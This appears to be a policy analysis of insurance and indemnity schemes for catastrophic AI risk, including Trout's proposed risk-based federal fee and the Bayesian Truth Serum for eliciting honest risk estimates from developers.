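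The Treasury must first certify an event as an act of terrorism, which it can do only if insured losses exceed $5 million. Federal payments begin only if certified attacks cause more than $200 million of insured losses in a year. Each insurer then bears losses up to 20% of its previous year's premiums for the types of insurance that TRIA covers. The Treasury pays 80% of the insurer's losses above that amount.

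For example, an insurer with $1 billion of these premiums has a deductible of $200 million. If an attack costs it $700 million, it pays the $200 million and a fifth of the remaining $500 million, or $300 million in all. The Treasury pays the other $400 million. TRIA also contains a cap. If all insured losses for the year pass $100 billion, neither the Treasury nor an insurer that has met its deductible has to pay for the excess.

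Insurers pay no fee in advance. After an attack, the Treasury can recover federal payments by adding a surcharge to commercial insurance policies across the country. The law requires it to do so for smaller payments, and to collect 140% of the amount it has to recover. For very large payments, recovery is partly optional.

An insurer may give a discount to a stadium owner who installs barriers. But in the example above, preventing the $700 million loss would save the insurer only $300 million, so it has less reason to offer one. The surcharge doesn't restore the missing incentive. A warehouse owner in Nebraska would pay it after an attack in New York, at the same rate as a business that had ignored warnings about its own security.

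A surcharge on AI developers after the event would have the same weakness. If every developer had to repay the state in proportion to its revenue, a developer that bought A would reduce the chance of a surcharge for everyone but keep only a small part of the saving.

No insurer has ever made a claim on the TRIA programme, according to its sponsor in the House, quoted in Legal Newsline's *House passes bill for insurers against acts of terrorism* (2026). But the private market still seems to depend on it. When TRIA lapsed briefly in December 2014, exclusions that insurers had prepared took effect automatically and terrorism cover became effectively unavailable, according to the Office of Senator Crapo's *Crapo Joins Bipartisan Group of Lawmakers to Introduce Legislation* (2026). Nuclear insurers also rely on TRIA, and have said that without it they would probably make all nuclear sites share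 a single limit for terrorism.

TRIA expires on 31 December 2027. The House voted in June 2026 to extend it by seven years and raise the $5 million certification threshold to $10 million from 2029. The Senate passed its own seven-year extension by unanimous consent on 28 September (Hemenway, 2026, *Full Senate Passes Measure to Reauthorize Federal Terrorism Insurance Backstop*). The two bills set different thresholds, and as of 29 September Congress still had to reconcile them (Rosanes, 2026, *Senate passes TRIA extension as House-Senate differences await resolution*).

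### Commercial space launch

Congress created the American indemnity scheme for space launches in 1988. A rocket that goes off course can kill bystanders, and a 1972 treaty makes the launching country liable for any damage on the ground, even if a private company built and flew the rocket. The United States could therefore owe foreign victims money even if it had not agreed to indemnify the company. It also wanted its launch industry to be able to compete with foreign launch providers whose governments offered similar protection.

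Each launch company needs a licence from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which calculates the launch's "maximum probable loss". For harm to outsiders, this is the largest loss that has at least a one in ten million chance. The FAA considers how the rocket might fail, where the debris would land, and how many people and buildings are there. The company must show that it can pay claims up to that amount, usually by buying insurance. The requirement never exceeds $500 million, or the most cover available worldwide at a reasonable price if that is less.

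If successful claims exceed the required insurance, the government may pay up to a further $1.5 billion in 1989 dollars, or about $4 billion today, if Congress approves the money. The launch company is liable for anything above that. A 2015 law extended the scheme to launch licence applications completed by 30 September 2025, so later applications depend on a further extension.

This scheme uses more information about the individual company than Price-Anderson or TRIA does. A launch company can lower its maximum probable loss, and so the amount of insurance it must buy, by choosing a flight path over the ocean instead of a town. Evidence about the rocket's reliability can also affect that amount. But the company pays nothing for the government's layer, so it saves nothing by reducing the risk of losses in that layer.

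The one in ten million threshold is also a poor guide to how much care a company should take. In the running example, Precaution A lowers the yearly chance of catastrophe to 1 in 1,000, which is still far above the threshold, so the maximum probable loss stays at $1 trillion. A shutdown system that limited the catastrophe to $200 billion would reduce the maximum probable loss, but the developer would still have to insure only $500 million because of the ceiling.

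### What a flat fee does to care

Suppose the state indemnifies the developer for the whole cost of a catastrophe, in return for a flat annual fee. The developer then keeps its $50 billion whatever happens, so A no longer saves it the $50 million a year that it saved under strict liability. Buying A would make the developer $300 million a year worse off, instead of $250 million.

Raising the fee doesn't solve this. At $2 billion a year, the fee would equal the harm the developer could expect to cause, and taxpayers would break even on average. But the developer would pay $2 billion with or without A.

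A high fee, like a crude insurance premium, could still discourage dangerous activity. A $2 billion fee would shut down the line of work described in the first section, which earned $500 million a year, but it might also shut down a much safer project with only $100 million of expected harm. To avoid that, the state would need to know which project was more dangerous.

The state could leave the developer responsible for the first part of any loss. A would save the developer $20 million a year if the developer had to pay the first $20 billion, but only $500,000 a year if it had to pay the first $500 million. Like an insurance deductible, this arrangement would mainly encourage the developer to prevent small accidents.

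Regulation can make up for this if the regulator knows what to require. After Fukushima, the NRC ordered the owners of certain reactors to install or improve vents that would work during a severe accident. It could do this because engineers had studied how the Japanese reactors failed. An AI regulator could order the developer to buy A only if it knew that A existed and had reason to think it worked. Under a flat-fee indemnity, the developer would have no financial reason to tell the regulator about A.

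### Evidence from fuel tanks

Petrol stations store fuel in underground tanks, which can corrode and leak into groundwater. US federal law requires owners to show that they can pay for a cleanup. Many states helped owners meet this requirement by setting up funds that covered leaks, financed by flat charges or fuel taxes. An owner with an old steel tank could therefore get the same protection, at the same price, as one with a new and much safer tank. Private insurers usually charge more for tanks that are more likely to leak.

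Michigan closed its state fund to new claims in 1995, so owners had to turn to private insurance. *Risk-Based Pricing and Risk-Reducing Effort* (2011), by Haitao Yin, Howard Kunreuther and Matthew White, uses 14 years of records on individual sites to compare Michigan with neighbouring states that kept their funds. The comparison helps separate the effect of the switch from improvements happening everywhere, such as better tanks.

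One study found that switching to private insurance reduced the number of tank leaks by more than 20%. Over eight years, this prevented more than 3,000 leaks in Michigan and saved over $400 million in cleanup costs and environmental harm. Owners seem to have responded to the higher price of insuring risky tanks by closing or replacing them before they leaked.

The records include only discovered leaks, so some of the fall might have come from owners checking less carefully once the state stopped paying. But this can't easily explain why they replaced risky tanks. The study is good evidence that a flat-fee fund makes owners less careful, and that the effect can be large.

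The tank study is much weaker evidence about rare catastrophes. Thousands of tanks leaked, so insurers could learn which kinds leaked most often. They could also check a tank's age and construction without relying on the owner's opinion of the risk. A typical leak in the study did roughly $130,000 of damage, which an insurer could easily pay. An insurer that covers a few AI developers has no comparable record of catastrophes and can't tell from a model's age whether it is likely to cause one.

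The Michigan reform also replaced flat charges with risk-based prices at the same time as it replaced a state fund with private insurers that could refuse to cover a bad tank. We therefore can't tell from the result how much safer the tanks would have become if the state had kept its fund and charged owners according to their risk.

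## A proposed indemnity with fees that follow the risk

Michigan's tank owners became more careful when the price of their insurance began to depend on their risk. Trout proposed a similar approach for AI in his 2024 paper on uninsurable risks, which is also the source of the two yardsticks in the first section. Under his AI Disaster Insurance Program, the federal government would charge risk-based fees to cover AI catastrophes too large for private insurers.

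### How the programme would work

Any developer that trains a model with more than a set amount of effective compute would have to join the programme. Effective compute is the number of calculations in a training run multiplied by a factor for the efficiency of the training methods. If a new technique lets a developer build the same model with half the calculations, the factor doubles and effective compute stays the same, so better methods alone wouldn't exempt the developer. A government body would estimate the factor, and Trout suggests the US AI Safety Institute, since renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. He doesn't specify where the threshold should be or how steeply the fee should rise above it, even in the July 2025 version of his paper.

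The developer would pay the state a fee for each training run, and in return the state would take over the developer's liability for the disasters the programme covers. In his companion paper, Trout would make developers strictly and exclusively liable for "Critical AI Occurrences", events that cause catastrophic losses or easily could have. A law might define them by the size of the loss, the type of technical failure, the kind of threat or what is damaged. He would reserve government help for losses that insurers can't cover at all.

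The fee would depend on two estimates. An agency such as the Department of Homeland Security would put a value on each type of disaster. A survey, perhaps yearly, would ask experts and developers how likely a model trained with a given amount of compute was to cause each type of disaster within a given period. A payment rule called the Bayesian Truth Serum would reward honest answers. The scale of fees would stay fixed until the next survey. A developer that skipped a survey couldn't train a new frontier model until the next one, and a developer that answered several in a row might get a small discount.

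Trout also wants an expiry date, a way of gradually moving the risk to the industry, or both. An expiry date may not achieve much by itself. Congress has extended Price-Anderson to 2065, and both houses voted this year to extend the terrorism programme again. Price-Anderson's gradual transfer of risk worked better, ending federal indemnity for large operating reactors within about 25 years.

### The fee in the running example

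The state would set the fee by multiplying the probability of each disaster by the value of the harm and adding up the results. The developer in the running example has a 0.2% annual chance of causing $1 trillion of harm, so its fee would be $2 billion a year. If that risk came from four equally dangerous training runs a year, the developer would pay $500 million for each.

The fee is 20 times the $100 million a year that the developer expects to lose under strict liability. No developer would pay that much voluntarily, so the programme has to be compulsory.

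If Precaution A halved the fee, the developer would spend $300 million to save $1 billion, and its net gain of $700 million would equal society's. The fee could also reward precautions that make a catastrophe smaller. The shutdown system that limited the damage to $200 billion could reduce the fee from $2 billion to $400 million, whereas it saved the developer nothing under strict liability. Both savings assume that each developer's fee falls when that developer becomes safer, which a later section examines.

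### Why indemnify developers directly?

Trout prefers indemnity to reinsurance because it leaves out the insurer. An insurer might not pass the state's incentives on to the right developer.

Suppose an insurer covers four developers with equal revenue, and the state lowers the insurer's bill by $1 billion when one of them buys A. If the insurer sets premiums by revenue, as many cyber insurers have done, each developer's premium falls by $250 million. The developer that bought A spent $300 million to save $250 million, so it would have been better off not buying it.

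Other proposals keep private insurers. Stetler (2025), in *Reinsuring AI*, would require developers to buy private insurance, add an industry-run pool, and have the federal government reinsure the rarest and largest losses. The advantage is that an insurer with its own money at risk has a reason to inspect its customers, as American Nuclear Insurers does. Under Trout's programme, the state would rely on the survey for much of the information an insurer would get from inspections.

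Trout now seems less certain. *Cristian Trout*, an undated MATS page on which he invites researchers to join a project in its fellowship programme, treats whether to insure AI companies or reinsure their insurers as a research question. It also raises the possibility that the state might require security measures without trying to price the risk.

### A tax on expected harm

The state can't compensate anyone after human extinction, but the fee could still deter a developer from risking it, because the developer pays beforehand. Trout says his programme can also be seen as a Pigouvian tax, a charge equal to the harm that an activity imposes on other people.

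For existential risk, the fee is only a tax, because the state's promise to pay would be worthless. This doesn't weaken the incentive, but "insurance" is the wrong word for this part of the programme, and politicians would have to defend it as a tax on dangerous research.

The programme could be a real indemnity for a $1 trillion disaster, provided the government could still tax or borrow enough to compensate victims. The fees wouldn't cover it, because at $2 billion a year the state would need 500 years to collect $1 trillion, and Trout recommends spending the fees on public programmes such as safety research.

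The tax and the promise to pay can therefore be separated. Suppose the state charged the developer $1.9 billion a year for the harm it couldn't pay for, and left it liable for the first $50 billion. A would save the developer $950 million in tax and $50 million in expected liability, the same $1 billion as under the full fee. The developer would therefore have the right incentive without any indemnity, though the state could also promise to pay victims whatever the developer couldn't.

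Trout argues for including the indemnity because it replaces a large, uncertain cost with a smaller, predictable one, and because it would lead to less litigation than Weil's punitive damages. Both are advantages, but the predictability mostly benefits the developer. These advantages justify an indemnity only if the state wants to keep the developer in business after a catastrophe as well as compensate the victims.

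### Paying for safety research

Trout would use some of the fees to fund research that makes AI safer. Suppose three developers each pay $2 billion a year in fees, and a research project would cut each developer's risk, and so its fee, by 5%. The project would save each developer $100 million a year, or $300 million in all. But a developer acting alone would spend at most $100 million on it for each year of benefit, and would prefer to let the others pay.

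To solve this, Trout borrows a method known as quadratic funding, or quadratic finance, from a 2019 paper by Vitalik Buterin, Zoë Hitzig and Glen Weyl. Developers and research institutions propose projects, developers give money to the ones they like, and the state tops up the gifts. If the gifts to a project are *c*₁, *c*₂ and so on, its total funding is:

*F* = (√*c*₁ + √*c*₂ + … + √*c*ₙ)²

Suppose three developers give a project $1 million, $4 million and $9 million. Counting in millions, the square roots are 1, 2 and 3, which add up to 6, and 6 squared is 36, so the project gets $36 million. The developers provide $14 million of that and the state provides $22 million. If one developer had given the whole $14 million, the state would have added nothing.

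The formula is designed to produce the right amount of research. At these levels, an extra dollar adds about $2 to the project's funding if it comes from the developer that gave $9 million, $3 if it comes from the one that gave $4 million, and $6 if it comes from the one that gave $1 million. Each developer stops giving when its next dollar would bring it only a dollar of benefit, so the last dollar of research must be worth about 50 cents, 33 cents and 17 cents to them respectively. These values add up to $1, which means the funding is at the level the developers would choose if they could all agree to share the cost.

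The calculation includes only the benefit to developers. Trout argues that the fees make developers care about everyone else's losses too, so only a few companies have to coordinate, rather than millions of potential victims. But if the fees are too low, developers will also undervalue the research.

The formula also assumes that developers decide independently. Suppose three developers each give $9 million to a different project. Each project gets $9 million, and the state pays nothing. If the developers agree to split their gifts equally among the three projects, each project gets $27 million and the state pays $54 million, although the developers spend no more. A single developer could do better still by secretly sending its $9 million through nine other organisations, which would raise its project's funding to $81 million.

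Trout acknowledges both dangers and says the system would need basic defences against them, but he doesn't design those defences. With so few frontier developers, a deal among them would be easy to arrange. It would also be hard to prove, because companies that support each other's projects may simply think the projects are good. Trout expects the projects to need little vetting, and accepts that quadratic funding needs more testing in practice.

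### Who decides what a catastrophe is worth?

The value placed on a disaster's harm affects the fee as much as the disaster's probability does, but Trout says much less about it. He leaves the valuation to an agency and doesn't explain how the agency should count the harm.

Past disasters show how much the method matters. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026), a report on building an AI insurance market, puts the total cost of the September 2001 attacks at about $150 billion in 2026 dollars, of which lost lives and property account for only $56 billion. An agency that included the wider economic damage would therefore charge nearly three times as much for a similar disaster as one that counted only lives and property. For the coronavirus pandemic, the same report counts more than $10 trillion of direct health-related losses in the United States, while Trout's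 January article puts the total US cost at roughly $16 trillion.

Extinction is far harder to value. Suppose the agency values each life at $10 million, a round figure close to what US agencies use when they assess safety rules. The deaths of 8 billion people would then count as $80 quadrillion of harm. A one-in-a-million chance each year would add $80 billion to a developer's annual fee, which is more than the developer in the running example owns. If the agency counted only the roughly 340 million people in the United States, the same risk would add $3.4 billion. Neither figure includes people who would otherwise have been born.

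A fee that no developer can pay is effectively a ban, a possibility Trout doesn't discuss. A ban might be the right policy for a model with a real chance of causing extinction, but Congress should probably decide that openly rather than leave it to an agency's choice of method. An agency that wanted to avoid a ban could choose a lower value, but the fee would then be less than the expected harm.

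### Is training compute a fair base?

A fee based on training compute could have the same fault as the old nuclear fee, which depended only on a reactor's size. Two developers that train models with the same amount of compute would pay the same fee, even if one tests its model in a secure, isolated system and the other gives its model access to the internet.

The danger also depends on what a developer does after training. In April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that can find unknown flaws in widely used software and exploit them. As Trout and colleagues describe, Anthropic didn't release it publicly but first gave access to companies that run critical infrastructure, so they could fix their systems before attackers had similar tools. A fee based only on training compute would have been the same if Anthropic had released the model to everyone on the first day.

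Trout partly answers this by surveying experts about disasters over a period of time, so they can allow for how developers will probably test and use their models. This would make the average fee more accurate, but it wouldn't give an individual developer a reason to delay a release. Like a premium based on size, a compute fee should also discourage very large training runs. A further charge at release, or for each unit of use, could reward some later caution, but Trout doesn't propose one.

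Charging for each run also creates a timing problem. Because the fees stay fixed between surveys, a developer that expected the next survey to raise them would have a reason to start training early, possibly just as experts were becoming more worried.

### Would the fee be bargained down?

A few rich companies would pay the fee, while the benefits would be spread across the whole population. The companies would therefore have more reason to lobby for a low fee than anyone else would have to lobby for a high one. Trout accepts that governments also struggle to charge according to risk, and notes that the National Flood Insurance Program has had difficulty setting prices and paying its costs. He also cites evidence that the American terrorism programme creates more moral hazard among insurers than similar programmes in other developed countries.

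The survey gives some protection because officials couldn't choose a lower probability themselves. But they would still choose the disasters, their values, the compute threshold and the efficiency factor. If lobbyists persuaded the agency to value the catastrophe in the running example at $250 billion instead of $1 trillion, the fee would fall from $2 billion to $500 million, even with the same survey results. A would then save the developer at most $250 million, so it would no longer be worth buying.

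The fee doesn't have to be perfect, though, because A would pay for itself as long as the agency valued the catastrophe above $300 billion. Even an underpriced fee could therefore do more than strict liability.

Trout has no detailed answer to the lobbying problem. On the MATS page, he calls pricing the critical challenge in designing a good government programme and warns that a badly designed one would just subsidise AI companies.

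### Care after the fee is paid

Suppose the developer has paid its $2 billion and then finds a weakness in its new model. Fixing it would cost $20 million and prevent $500 million of expected harm. Under strict liability, the developer would fix it because doing so would save it $25 million. A full indemnity makes the developer less careful in this case, because it has already paid for the year and saves nothing unless the repair lowers a later fee.

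The Oil Spill Liability Trust Fund gets most of its money from a fixed tax on each barrel of oil, so careful and careless companies pay the same rate. Trout expects funds of this kind to produce the worst moral hazard of any form of insurance, and thinks they are reasonable only alongside strict regulation. A compute fee that did not depend on a developer's safety work would be open to the same criticism.

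He would presumably reply that his fee does respond to risk, and that a developer that ignores a weakness this year will pay for it later. But the survey's respondents have to learn about the weakness first, and the developer would have little reason to tell them.

He doesn't expect the fee to replace regulation. In their 2026 report, Trout and colleagues suggest that the state could demand security measures and more transparency in return for covering the largest losses. A rule requiring developers to fix known weaknesses would help in this example if inspectors could find out what the developer knew.

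Trout doesn't say whether a developer that deliberately ignored a danger would keep its indemnity. If it did, the state would be protecting the most reckless companies from the consequences of their actions. Otherwise, a court would have to decide after the catastrophe whether the developer had been reckless, and developers would again be unsure of their costs, which Trout promises to make predictable.

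## Getting honest risk estimates from developers

Trout's fee depends on a survey, and some of the respondents will work for the companies that pay the fee. Those companies know most about their own risks, but reporting a higher risk would raise their fee. The state can't check their answers. If a developer estimates the annual chance of a catastrophe at 0.1% but the true chance is 1%, there is still about a four-in-five chance that twenty years will pass without one.

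The usual way to get honest forecasts is to wait for the outcome and reward the people who came closest. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (Lehmann, 2024) explains why this fails for disasters. Suppose a manager asks an employee how likely the firm is to go bankrupt next quarter, and promises to pay a bonus at the end of the quarter if the estimate is accurate. A bankrupt firm won't pay the bonus, so the employee's best answer is zero, whatever she believes. Experts forecasting a global catastrophe have the same incentive, because they wouldn't expect to be paid if it happened.

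The reward would be too weak to encourage honest estimates even if developers could count on receiving it. Forecasting contests often score people by the square of their error. If a perfect forecast earned $1 million under such a rule, a forecaster who believed the chance of a catastrophe was 0.2% would expect to lose only $4 by reporting zero.

### How the Bayesian Truth Serum works

Trout's solution is the Bayesian Truth Serum, which the MIT professor Drazen Prelec published in 2004. It scores people's answers without requiring anyone to know the correct one. Each respondent answers a multiple-choice question and predicts what share of respondents will choose each answer. A respondent scores well if more people chose her answer than the group predicted, and if her own predictions were accurate.

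A respondent who chooses answer *k* receives:

*Score* = ln(*x*ₖ / *m*ₖ) + *α* × Σⱼ *x*ⱼ ln(*y*ⱼ / *x*ⱼ)

Here *x*ₖ is the share of respondents who chose *k*, and *m*ₖ is the geometric mean of everyone's predictions of that share. The respondent's own prediction for answer *j* is *y*ⱼ, and Σⱼ sums over all possible answers. The positive number *α* sets how much accurate prediction counts.

Suppose the state asks whether a type of model has more than a 0.1% chance each year of causing a catastrophe. If 60% of respondents say "yes", but respondents predicted on average that 45% would, each "yes" respondent scores ln(0.60/0.45), or 0.29, and each "no" respondent scores ln(0.40/0.55), or –0.32. With *α* set at 1, someone who predicted exactly 60% loses nothing on the second part of the score, someone who predicted 45% loses 0.05, and someone who predicted 20% loses 0.38. The state would then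 multiply each score by a sum of money.

Weaver and Prelec (2013), in *Creating Truth-Telling Incentives with the Bayesian Truth Serum*, explain why this rewards honesty. People treat their own opinions and experiences as evidence about other people's, so someone who cheats on their taxes usually thinks cheating is more common than an honest taxpayer does. The cheat therefore expects the group, which includes honest taxpayers, to underestimate how many people will admit to cheating, and so sees "yes" as the better answer. The same reasoning leads an honest taxpayer to prefer "no".

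A numerical example shows how this could work for AI. Suppose respondents initially think a type of model is equally likely to be dangerous or safe, and that 80% of them will have seen worrying evidence if it is dangerous, but only 30% if it is safe. A respondent who has seen such evidence expects 66% of the others to say "yes", while one who hasn't expects 41%. Under the first part of the formula, each expects to score higher by answering honestly. The worried respondent expects 0.08 for "yes" and –0.37 for "no", while the other expects 0.12 for "no" and –0.29 for "yes".

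### The conditions that developers break

Prelec proved that honesty is an equilibrium, which means that a respondent who expects everyone else to be honest cannot expect to gain by lying. The proof assumes that respondents start with the same beliefs and change them only in response to their own evidence, so that people who give the same answer also make the same predictions. It also assumes that respondents care only about their scores, and that there are enough of them that one answer hardly changes the share giving each answer.

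Developers don't meet the last condition, because they also care about the fee. Each knows that the others do too, and so has little reason to expect honesty from them.

Experts probably don't share starting beliefs about AI either. Lehmann reports that people in published studies often start with very different beliefs. *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning* (2026), which uses Prelec's method to train language models, notes a related weakness that Prelec identified. The reward for honesty shrinks towards zero if people give the same answer for different reasons. One expert might say "yes" because she fears cyberattacks and another because he fears engineered viruses. Her evidence about cyberattacks is then of little use for predicting how many others will say "yes".

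The method also rewards honesty least when only one developer has the evidence, which is the kind of evidence the survey is supposed to reveal. Suppose an unpublished test convinces a developer that its model is dangerous, and the developer knows that nobody else has seen anything similar. It expects 5% of respondents to say "yes" anyway, and expects everyone to predict 5%. Neither answer would then be surprisingly common, so both would score zero and the developer would gain nothing by telling the truth. The method works better for evidence that several companies have each found separately.

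Finally, the method needs a fixed list of answers, so the state would have to offer probability ranges. In the running example, a range from 0.1% to 1% would cover fees from $1 billion to $10 billion. Narrower ranges would make the fee more precise, but the state would need more respondents to measure how many people chose each one.

### Trout's repairs

Trout knows that developers have a conflict of interest and suggests several ways to deal with it, including much larger rewards. Suppose the state sets the fee by averaging the estimates of 100 respondents, including the developer, who all believe the risk is 0.2%. If the developer reports zero instead, the average falls by a hundredth of its value and the developer saves $20 million on its $2 billion fee. In the earlier case, lying lowered a worried respondent's score by about 0.45 points. At that rate, each point would have to be worth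 about $45 million to offset the saving.

No independent expert could accept those stakes, because in the same case an honest expert who had seen nothing worrying would lose about $28 million if the model was dangerous and most people said "yes". The state could solve this by paying experts at a much lower rate, since they have no fee to protect. But developers would still win or lose tens of millions of dollars depending on how other people answered, and even honest ones could lose.

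Another suggestion is to leave a developer's answer out when calculating its own fee. The developer then saves nothing by understating the risk, but its answer still affects what its competitors pay. If it said 2% instead of 0.2%, each competitor's fee would rise by about $180 million. Trout counts this effect on competitors as an advantage because it would tempt developers to break any agreement to give low answers, but it would also tempt them to exaggerate the risk. If three developers all did so, each would pay about $360 million more than it should.

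If a developer's own answer is left out when its fee is calculated, the fee no longer reflects what the developer knows about its models, except where other respondents know it too. The state could reduce the temptation to overstate or understate the risk by using the median estimate, which a single answer hardly changes. But the median would also hardly change if one developer honestly reported a danger nobody else had found.

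Trout would also make sure that most respondents were independent experts. This should help developers trust that most answers will be honest, but the experts will know less than the developers about unreleased models. Many leading researchers also have ties to AI companies, a problem that van der Merwe and colleagues raised about expert witnesses. Experts with no financial interest could still change their estimates to move the fee if they want to slow AI development or speed it up.

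Trout proposes heavy fines for collusion and modest rewards for whistleblowers. These should deter a written agreement, but developers don't need one to realise that low answers reduce everyone's fees. In an experiment that Lehmann reviews, online workers repeatedly played a simple game with a similar scoring method called peer prediction. They soon learned to coordinate on false answers that paid more. Workers who received a fixed payment were more honest. The game was unusually easy to exploit, but a yearly survey of a few large companies would also give those companies many chances to learn to coordinate.

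If *α* is 1, the scores in the Bayesian Truth Serum add up to zero, so respondents can't all raise their scores by colluding. But developers can still collude to lower the fee for everyone, whatever their scores.

Trout would also ban participants from surveying experts shortly before the government does. If respondents already know how others will answer, their own evidence no longer affects their predictions, and the reward for honesty disappears. A ban on private surveys may not be enough, because a public survey of researchers already exists (*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, which Trout cites), and anyone could roughly infer the previous official survey's findings from the government's fee scale.

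### What the experiments found

Trout cites Weaver and Prelec's experiments as evidence that the method works, though he says it needs more tests. Weaver and Prelec showed people a list of items such as brands, historical figures and scientific terms, and asked which ones they recognised. A third of the items were invented, so claiming to recognise them was a sign of dishonesty or carelessness. Some people also received a payment for every item they claimed to know. The table gives the share of invented items that people claimed to recognise.

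| | First experiment (133 people) | Second experiment (117 people) |
|---|---|---|
| No special incentive | 20% | 24% |
| Paid to exaggerate | 42% | 55% |
| Bayesian Truth Serum | 14% | 13% |
| Both | 14% | 16% |

These results show that the method can overcome a financial reason to lie, but in the first experiment the reward for honesty was about twice the reward for lying. A person in the group with both incentives could typically have gained $4.17 by claiming to recognise everything, while the reward for honesty, a $25 prize for the top third of scorers, was worth $8.33 on average. Weaver and Prelec made the reward for honesty larger on purpose, and warn that anyone using the method must do the same. At the same ratio, a developer that could save $20 million by lying would need to expect about $40 million for being honest.

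Another of their experiments gave people a reason to exaggerate and compared the method with a signed promise to tell the truth. People claimed to recognise 21% of the invented items under the Bayesian Truth Serum and 52% after signing the promise. In a different test, 114 people voted on whether everyone in the study should give $4 to an arts agency. Support was 44% when the vote was real and 76% when it was hypothetical, but hypothetical support fell to 47% with the Bayesian Truth Serum.

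Lehmann objects that in most experiments of this kind, researchers usually tell people that honest answers will earn them more money, without explaining the formula. The experiments therefore test whether people believe the claim, and they might give the same results if nobody calculated a score. In one of Weaver and Prelec's experiments, 27 people saw what each answer had earned them but were told nothing about honesty. They claimed to recognise fewer invented items as the survey went on, which suggests that the payments themselves had some effect. The study was small, however, and a developer with millions of dollars at stake would hire someone to examine the formula.

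Later results have been mixed. Lehmann describes a study in which the method changed people's answers to four of seven philosophical questions, and a follow-up with different questions that found no effect. Neville and Williams (2025), in *Does Truth Pay?*, assigned 877 people to three groups and asked them ten questions about sensitive subjects such as sexism and ageism. They expected the Bayesian Truth Serum to make people more willing to admit to unpopular opinions. Instead, people in the two groups that used it agreed less with the unpopular statements than people who received ordinary pay. Paying some of the bonuses halfway through, to show that the money was real, did not significantly help.

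The researchers in that study couldn't measure exactly how honest anyone was, because they didn't know people's real opinions. Their result still contradicts what they had predicted in advance, and their sample was much larger than Weaver and Prelec's.

None of the experiments on the Bayesian Truth Serum described here concerned rare catastrophes. Perhaps the closest use that Lehmann reviews is a survey of experts on future energy prices. The scores made little sense. Experts who predicted that Australian oil prices would rise by 11% to 25%, or by more than 50%, would have earned high scores, but those who predicted a rise in between would have lost points. Lehmann concludes that policymakers shouldn't use this method or its rivals yet, because the evidence is too weak.

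### Turning many estimates into one fee

Even if everyone answers honestly, the state has to combine their answers into a single probability, and its choice of average could affect the result more than the lies the survey is designed to prevent. Suppose 60 of 100 respondents put the annual chance of a $1 trillion catastrophe at 0.02%, another 30 put it at 0.2%, and the last 10 put it at 5%. The mean of these answers is about 0.57%, nearly 29 times the median of 0.02%.

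| Average | Probability | Annual fee | Saving if Precaution A halves the fee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median | 0.02% | $200 million | $100 million |
| Geometric mean | 0.07% | $690 million | $350 million |
| Ordinary mean | 0.57% | $5.7 billion | $2.9 billion |

Because A costs $300 million, the developer would refuse to buy it if the state used the median, barely gain from it under the geometric mean, and readily buy it under the ordinary mean. Ten people's estimates account for nearly nine-tenths of the fee in the last row. These people may be the only ones who understand the danger, or they may be wrong, and the Bayesian Truth Serum doesn't show which of these is true. Trout doesn't specify which average the state should use.

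Prelec and his colleagues later proposed choosing the answer that was more popular than people had predicted. If 35% of respondents said "yes" but respondents had predicted, on average, that 20% would, this rule would choose "yes" even though most people disagreed. In principle, a well-informed minority could win. The rule beat simple majority voting in the original tests, but Lehmann reports that other studies found little or no improvement. The rule also only chooses between fixed answers, so the state would need another method to get a precise probability.

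### Prediction markets and other peer scoring

*Collective Revelation* lists three useful features of any method for combining expert opinions: it rewards honesty, gives more weight to better-informed experts, and works without an observed outcome. Prediction markets, ordinary scoring rules and the Bayesian Truth Serum each have only some of these features. In a prediction market, people trade contracts that pay out if an event happens, so the price reflects how likely they think it is. An ordinary market therefore needs an observed outcome, and a contract that pays out after a global catastrophe may be worthless to its owner.

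Some researchers have tried markets that pay according to their own closing price instead. In one experiment that Lehmann reviews, people used such a market to estimate the share of black balls in an urn, and did as well as people in an ordinary market. But they used play money, and many failed a test of whether they understood the instructions. Using such a market to set fees would be risky, because traders would only have to guess what other traders would pay at the end, and a developer facing a $2 billion fee could afford to push the price down.

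A market could more easily forecast smaller incidents, such as an AI system causing $100 million of damage within a year. The state would then have to decide what those forecasts implied about catastrophes, which is close to the problem juries would face under Weil's proposal. A method called choice-matching is designed to make this connection automatically. Each respondent answers two questions, only the second of which can be checked, and part of her reward depends on how well people who gave her answer to the first question did on the second. Someone who thinks catastrophe is likely should want to be grouped with people who forecast next year's incidents the same way she does.

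This works only if respondents think the two questions are closely related. Researchers used choice-matching to ask people in Warsaw how much they would pay for solar panels, with a second question about donations to reforestation. Only 54% thought that someone willing to pay more for the panels would also give more to reforestation, and up to 25% thought the opposite. AI experts could disagree just as much about whether minor accidents predict major ones.

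Simpler methods reward people for predicting what a well-informed group will say. In one trial, 1,284 people made forecasts on ten questions. Those who earned more for matching the forecasts of people with excellent records were significantly more accurate than people with no such incentive, and almost as accurate as people paid according to the real outcomes. In another study, scoring each forecast against a combination of other people's forecasts improved estimates of unlikely events. That study is more relevant to catastrophes than Weaver and Prelec's lists of names. But a developer with secret evidence would still do best by giving the answer it expected from people who hadn't seen the evidence.

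Rewards can also make people work harder. In an experiment on peer betting, in which people bet on how others will answer, participants could do an unpaid task to get more information before choosing an answer. Those who bet did more of these tasks than those with no such incentive, and the extra work made them more accurate. An independent expert might likewise spend more time studying a model if a better estimate earned more money.

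A reward that favours honesty on average may still fail to get honest answers if respondents like to gamble. *Stochastically Dominant Peer Prediction* (2025) examines the Peer Truth Serum, which pays people more for agreeing on an answer that is usually rare. Honesty earns the most on average, but a lie can raise the chance of the highest possible score, so some people would prefer to lie. This matters if the state pays only the best scorers, as most of the experiments in Lehmann's review did.

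### Audits and disclosure

Lehmann recommends checking developers' answers against the truth whenever possible. The state can't observe the chance of a catastrophe, but it can observe many of the facts a developer uses to estimate it, such as test results and security failures. It can require developers to disclose these facts, and it can send auditors to look for omissions. A court can also more easily punish a developer for inventing a test result than for having an optimistic opinion.

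Trout prefers the survey to relying heavily on inspections because he expects it to cost less and to collect information from more people. It would also let a developer report how dangerous its work is without revealing details that might help an attacker. But the state would receive a number without the evidence behind it, so it couldn't tell whether the developer had estimated the risk carefully.

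An auditor can find only what the developer has recorded or what the auditor can test, and disclosure duties, like liability, may discourage a developer from looking for bad results. Neither audits nor disclosure produce a probability, so somebody would still have to estimate the risk. But the survey's respondents would have more evidence, and developers could withhold less from them.

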